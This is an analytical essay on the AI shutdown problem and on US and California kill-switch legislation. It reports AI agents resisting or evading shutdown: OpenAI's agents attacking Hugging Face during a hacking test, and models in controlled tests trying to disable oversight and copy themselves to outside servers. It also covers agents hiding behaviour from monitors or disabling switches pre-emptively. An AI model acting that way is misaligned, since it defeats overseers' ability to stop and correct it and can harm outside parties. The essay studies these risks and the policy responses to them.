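Thorstad's last argument is that agents perform worse when they have no preference about how long they last. Suppose an agent's life lasts two steps, or five if it presses a button, and it needs the extra steps to collect a second coin. An ordinary agent learns to press the button and collect both coins. An agent with no preference between the two lengths presses it only about half the time, however valuable the second coin is. Thorstad calls this loss a "safety tax" and says it may not be worth accepting if the danger is smaller than critics believe. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness does not count this loss.

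### Answers to Thorstad

Defenders of the shutdown problem can accept that the coffee argument needs more premises and still object to how Thorstad handles shutdown requests. In his version of Thornley's model, people make the request before the agent decides whether to tamper with the switch. But an agent might disable the switch before anyone asks, or hide its behaviour so that nobody sees a reason to ask. Similarly, nobody asked OpenAI's agents to stop attacking Hugging Face while OpenAI did not know about the attack. Thorstad's definition requires that an agent not prevent shutdown requests, but his argument covers only how an agent responds to them, so it does not show that an agent would meet this requirement.

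A request may also fail to persuade the agent. In the off-switch game, a small chance of human error is enough to make an agent that is 99 per cent confident in its plan prefer to ignore the human. Thorstad reasonably expects an emphatic warning of catastrophe to count for more than an ordinary refusal, but how much more depends on what the agent believes about the people giving the warning. He cites Neth's objections without answering them in detail.

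Thornley's doubts about training apply here too. An agent that has learned to respect requests in familiar situations may not respect them in others, or when it has unusually much to gain. Thorstad answers that imperfect obedience is far from a willingness to cause a catastrophe. His dog does not always obey him, he writes, but "he will not eat me". This is a fair point about human extinction, but it is less reassuring about smaller disasters that also need to be stopped, such as an agent emptying a company's bank account, which Thorstad's narrower question leaves out.

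The two sides also disagree about who has the burden of proof. Thorstad is assessing an argument for existential risk, so he can reasonably ask its supporters to supply the missing premises. Engineers, however, do not assume that a valve will close just because nobody has proved that it will stick. By the same standard, someone who relies on an off switch would need positive evidence that the agent will accept shutdown.

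The size of the safety tax depends on the job. When staff decide how long an agent runs, as they would for one that pays invoices, little is lost if the agent makes no effort to run longer. The tax could be high for an agent that must keep itself working for months without supervision, such as one controlling a distant spacecraft.

### What a theorem can tell us about real systems

A theorem about an idealised agent applies to a real one only to the extent that its assumptions hold. Neth argues that strong assumptions allow interesting guarantees of AI safety but may not describe real systems, while weak ones cover more systems but support weaker guarantees. He also notes that nothing in the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximising expected value. Soares and colleagues called their work a toy model and did not expect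 anyone to install its shutdown button in a real agent.

Theorems are more useful for testing claims of safety. If a developer says its agent will always defer because it is unsure what people want, the hotel example shows that this reason is insufficient. The example works even though Rob and Alice are imaginary, because the claim was meant to hold for every agent of that kind.

Developers can also use Thornley's theorems as a checklist. To be sure that an agent with a preference about shutdown will not tamper with the button in the situation he describes, a developer must be sure that the agent violates at least one of the six assumptions. A developer who is only 60 per cent confident of that can be at most 60 per cent confident that the agent will leave the button alone. Violating an assumption is not enough by itself, since an agent with inconsistent preferences might tamper for some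 other reason.

Nobody can yet reliably check whether a large model would accept being switched off. Developers can watch what it does, but a model that complies may have a general respect for the off switch, or it may only have learned to avoid the particular tricks that its trainers penalised. The theorems give no probabilities, so they can't be used to calculate an AI system's probability of failure on demand, meaning the chance that it won't accept a command to stop.

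An agent that cannot reach its off switch, such as MuZero, can be shut down without its consent. Soares and colleagues warn against relying on this alone, because a system smarter than its designers may find a way around barriers they thought were secure. They would rather build an agent that has no reason to look for a way around. Developers can and should do both, in case training produces the wrong preferences or the barrier has a flaw.

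## Laws and proposals on who may order an AI shutdown

An AI developer might resist shutting down its own system, because a shutdown costs it money and cuts off its customers, while the danger may fall mostly on other people. When the US government wanted to restrict two Anthropic models in June 2026, it relied on export controls, which Congress had written for other purposes. Members of Congress and the governor of California have since proposed laws on AI shutdowns, but none had passed by early December.

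The proposals differ in who would decide:

| Proposal | Who could decide to stop a model | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The developer or the Secretary of Homeland Security | In a House committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer | Blocked in the Senate in September |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new federal department | In committee |
| California's recommendations | State officials, if the developer cannot or will not act | Draft bills awaiting a new legislature |

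### Earlier rules

SB 1047, a 2024 bill in the California Legislature, would have required developers of very large models to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before training began. A full shutdown meant stopping both training and use of the model, but only for copies the developer controlled. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

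Sixteen AI companies signed voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to define limits on the risks they would tolerate, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep it within those limits. Each company sets its own limits, and the commitments give no government the power to order a stop.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which is binding, covers high-risk systems such as software that screens job applicants. The people overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. This is close to how engineers describe an emergency shutdown. The organisation using the system controls the button, so an employer could stop its own recruitment software but not the model behind it. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other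 safety laws cover.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Lieu's draft of the bill is dated ten days earlier, so some details may have changed.

The draft applies to AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. A company falls under it if it offers such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year through CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency. Each company would have to maintain the ability to do four things:

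- stop the system's inference
- end users' access to it
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk
- shut the system down

The draft does not define "shut down", so it is unclear what the fourth ability adds to the first. The term might include stopping training, which SB 1047 explicitly included. The draft also sets no time limit for shutdowns and does not require companies to test them. The department could add these details when it writes the rules, but the only technical standards the draft orders it to publish are voluntary.

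A company that finds a technical defect and corrects it within 30 days commits no violation. This rewards honest testing, because a company that finds its off switch broken can avoid a fine by fixing it in time. But a company that never tests its switch may discover the defect only in an emergency.

When writing the rules, the Secretary must consider a graduated set of measures for a company to take when there is a credible risk of an incident. The company could slow the system down, disable one of its capabilities, suspend it, shut it down completely, or move customers to a backup or an earlier version. Returning to an earlier version can make an incident worse, as it did when Knight Capital reverted its trading software and increased its losses.

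### The emergency order

The Secretary could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their agreement. Four kinds of event count:

- Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a system down.
- Unintended conduct by a system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
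- A system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A loss of control, in which a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

Only the second kind requires actual harm, so the government could often act before anyone was hurt, but it could not act on a risk alone. In the sponsors' press release, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes a wider power. He writes that the government could act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". In the draft, a credible risk matters for the rules on graduated measures, but an emergency order requires an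 incident that has already happened.

A company that receives an order must preserve the model weights and operating records, tell users how the order may affect them, and confirm that it has complied. The department must then check compliance through an audit, an inspection or the system's own data.

The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the request fails if the Secretary does not answer within five days. The order remains in force throughout. If a request suspended the order, the shutdown could come a week late, whereas the attack on Hugging Face lasted only two days. The company may also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. The draft does not say whether the court can suspend the order while it considers the petition, and it sets no end date for an order or procedure for lifting one once the danger has passed.

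Fines reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, so the higher fine would cost it about 15 per cent of its revenue, and paying might be cheaper than switching off its main model. The department could also ask the Attorney General to take the company to court, which would probably deter a company of that size more than the fines.

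The draft would require companies to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning about it. It exempts the nonpublic information they submit from freedom of information laws. That would protect trade secrets and details of weaknesses, but outsiders would not get the kind of failure record that Norway publishes for its shutdown valves.

### The incidents of June and July

The bill's definitions cast doubt on its sponsors' claim, made in a press release, that it addresses the problems behind both the June suspension of Anthropic's models and the July attack on Hugging Face.

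Under the bill, a covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system to find its faults. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a structured test of their hacking ability. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that OpenAI had not released the model it was testing, while the bill covers systems that companies offer to others.

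The government could argue that the attack was no longer part of the test, because the draft defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and an environment is not controlled if its agents are breaking into another company. But the draft does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could answer that the test was still running. The draft may have this gap because it dates from 13 July, when OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible, so the drafters could not have planned for this case.

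It makes sense to exclude tests because testers try to provoke models into hiding their actions or resisting shutdown, and companies might test less if every success counted as an incident. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which supports the bill, cites controlled tests in which models tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. The bill would exempt those events. The sponsors could keep the exemption but count any incident that reaches computers outside the test.

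A wider definition would not have stopped the attack, which was over before OpenAI knew about it. The 15-day limit would not have sped up disclosure either, because OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July and, counting from 20 July, would have had until 4 August to report it. An order might still have helped with the shutdown that followed, because a government audit might have found the version that OpenAI overlooked until 29 July.

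The exemption for tests would not apply to the June suspension, because the public was using the models. But according to Anthropic, officials acted after somebody showed them a way around a model's safeguards, which is not clearly one of the four kinds of incident. If it is not, the Secretary could not have issued an emergency order, and the government might have turned to export controls again.

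### Other bills in Congress

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, proposed a narrower law, the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require advanced AI models sold in the United States to have a kill switch but let the companies decide whether to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

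Paul wanted a bipartisan committee to study the risks first, and Kennedy replied that another study could only cause more delay. Paul's concern about vague requirements is reasonable, because a law that requires a kill switch without defining one could apply to almost any software. Kennedy's bill would not help either if a developer refused to use its switch. The Senate can still consider the bill through its normal procedures.

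The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently ban the development of AI that outperforms people at most intellectual tasks. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, it would also create a Department of Artificial Intelligence that could order dangerous systems to be disconnected from the internet, modified or made inoperative. Companies would need the department's approval before deploying the most advanced models.

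Lieu wanted Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before its term ended on 3 January 2027, but on 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. If it does not pass in time, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. Democrats will control both chambers of that Congress, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), and Lieu will join the House leadership. But President Trump has opposed new limits on AI and can veto a bill. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring sees support in both parties for measures such as kill switches, but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under a divided government.

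### California's proposal

After the summer's incidents, Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September that *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) describes as a revival of parts of the bill he had vetoed. The order gave state agencies until 16 November to report on whether a kill switch was feasible, according to The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026), but it did not impose one.

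*Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (Random Lengths News, 2026) lists proposals the agencies had to consider. One was to have an independent organisation check continually that the switch works. Another was to expand the legal definition of a safety incident to include a loss of control such as the attack on Hugging Face, which the federal bill appears not to cover.

*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations on 18 November that would let California order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The developer would be responsible first for containing its system. The state would step in if the developer refused to act (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*) or could not (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills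 Within 30 Days*). This arrangement makes use of the developer's better knowledge of its system, but officials may lose time establishing that the developer has failed.

Under the proposal described in UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of the system before issuing an emergency order. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and withdraw the order once the immediate danger had passed. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. After each order, the state's emergency office would investigate what had happened and update its safety guidance.

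Unlike Lieu's draft, this would let California act on an imminent threat before any incident and require its orders to end when the danger ends. If Anthropic was right that the danger was minor, the June suspension might have been shorter under California's procedure, because the company could have presented its evidence to a judge immediately.

California's plan also puts more emphasis on whether the switch works. According to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, developers would prepare with their cloud providers to stop training, disable agents and restrict access. Independent specialists would regularly run something close to a proof test, checking whether a model could resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers.

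California's existing law, SB 53, gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to a State Assembly analysis. The recommendations would cut the 15 days to 48 hours. Lieu's draft has no shorter limit for imminent threats.

Newsom wanted the legislature to pass the necessary laws before he left office in January. On 1 December he said he would issue another order the following week so that agencies could start preparing, according to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026). Such an order cannot give the state a shutdown power it lacks. The new legislature planned to meet for about two hours on 7 December and then adjourn until 4 January, the day Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office. Chris Micheli, an expert on the legislature, told KALW that an earlier special session was unlikely (*Newsom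 raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability*, 2026). Becerra has promised to work for "real shutdown authority".

Congress could also limit what California does. The FRONTIER Act, another House bill, would prevent states from adding obligations on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's description of the bill does not list shutdown orders among those areas, but California's plan depends on audits and reports to show when an order is needed. One of the bill's two sponsors has since proposed letting states keep stricter rules.

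### Objections and replies

Paul's main objection concerns services that depend on AI. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Under Lieu's draft, most would not, because few medical products earn $500 million a year. But if the product runs on a large developer's model, an order against the developer would stop it too.

The sponsors point to the graduated response, which would let the government ask for a slowdown or the disabling of one capability instead of a complete shutdown. The department must also consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules. These provisions help only if the customer has a backup. The draft lists backups as a measure to consider, but it requires neither a backup nor notice before a shutdown.

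Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, replies that control makes AI more useful. He compares a kill switch to the brakes that let a car go fast, and expects developers who can stop their agents to win customers in riskier markets. This is a good argument for having a switch. The sponsors also cite a poll in which 86 per cent of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability. Neither the argument nor the poll settles whether the government should be able to use the switch.

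Opponents also fear that a government could misuse the power. Paul warned that open-ended government authority over such a switch could harm the use of AI across the economy, according to the Turkish news report *ABD Senatosunda, "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi*. That objection applies more to Lieu's bill than to Kennedy's, which leaves the switch with the companies. Under Lieu's draft, the official who issues an order also decides the first appeal, and some of the grounds for an order are broad. For example, a system that ignores an instruction in a "high-stakes context" could count as out of control. The draft does not define that phrase, so an administration that disliked a company could try to interpret it broadly.

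Lieu argues that the federal government needs a clear process because it has already shut down models without one. His draft requires a finding that an incident has occurred and a report to Congress, and it allows for court review, all of which make misuse harder to hide. It would also be useful for each order to expire after, say, seven days unless a court renewed it. The government could still act at once, but a company would not have to wait for the Secretary to admit a mistake.

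A required off switch also gives attackers something to seize, as earlier triggering attacks show. The danger is smaller under Lieu's bill than with a kill switch built into every chip, because the government would send an order to the company rather than control the switch itself. Someone who broke into the department's computers would still have to convince the company that a forged order was genuine. But an intruder at the company could use the switch directly, and the draft sets no security requirements for it. The company might not have to report such an attack, because the draft counts sabotaging a shutdown as a covered incident but not maliciously triggering one.

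None of these laws could recall model weights that people have already downloaded. California's report acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable. Lieu's draft would cover some of them, because it applies to whoever runs a large model as a service and earns enough from it, even if another company developed the model. A large cloud provider might have to stop a freely available model on its own servers, but a small company or a criminal group running the same model would fall below the revenue threshold. The Secretary could lower that threshold, but an order works only if the government can find the people running the model and make them obey.
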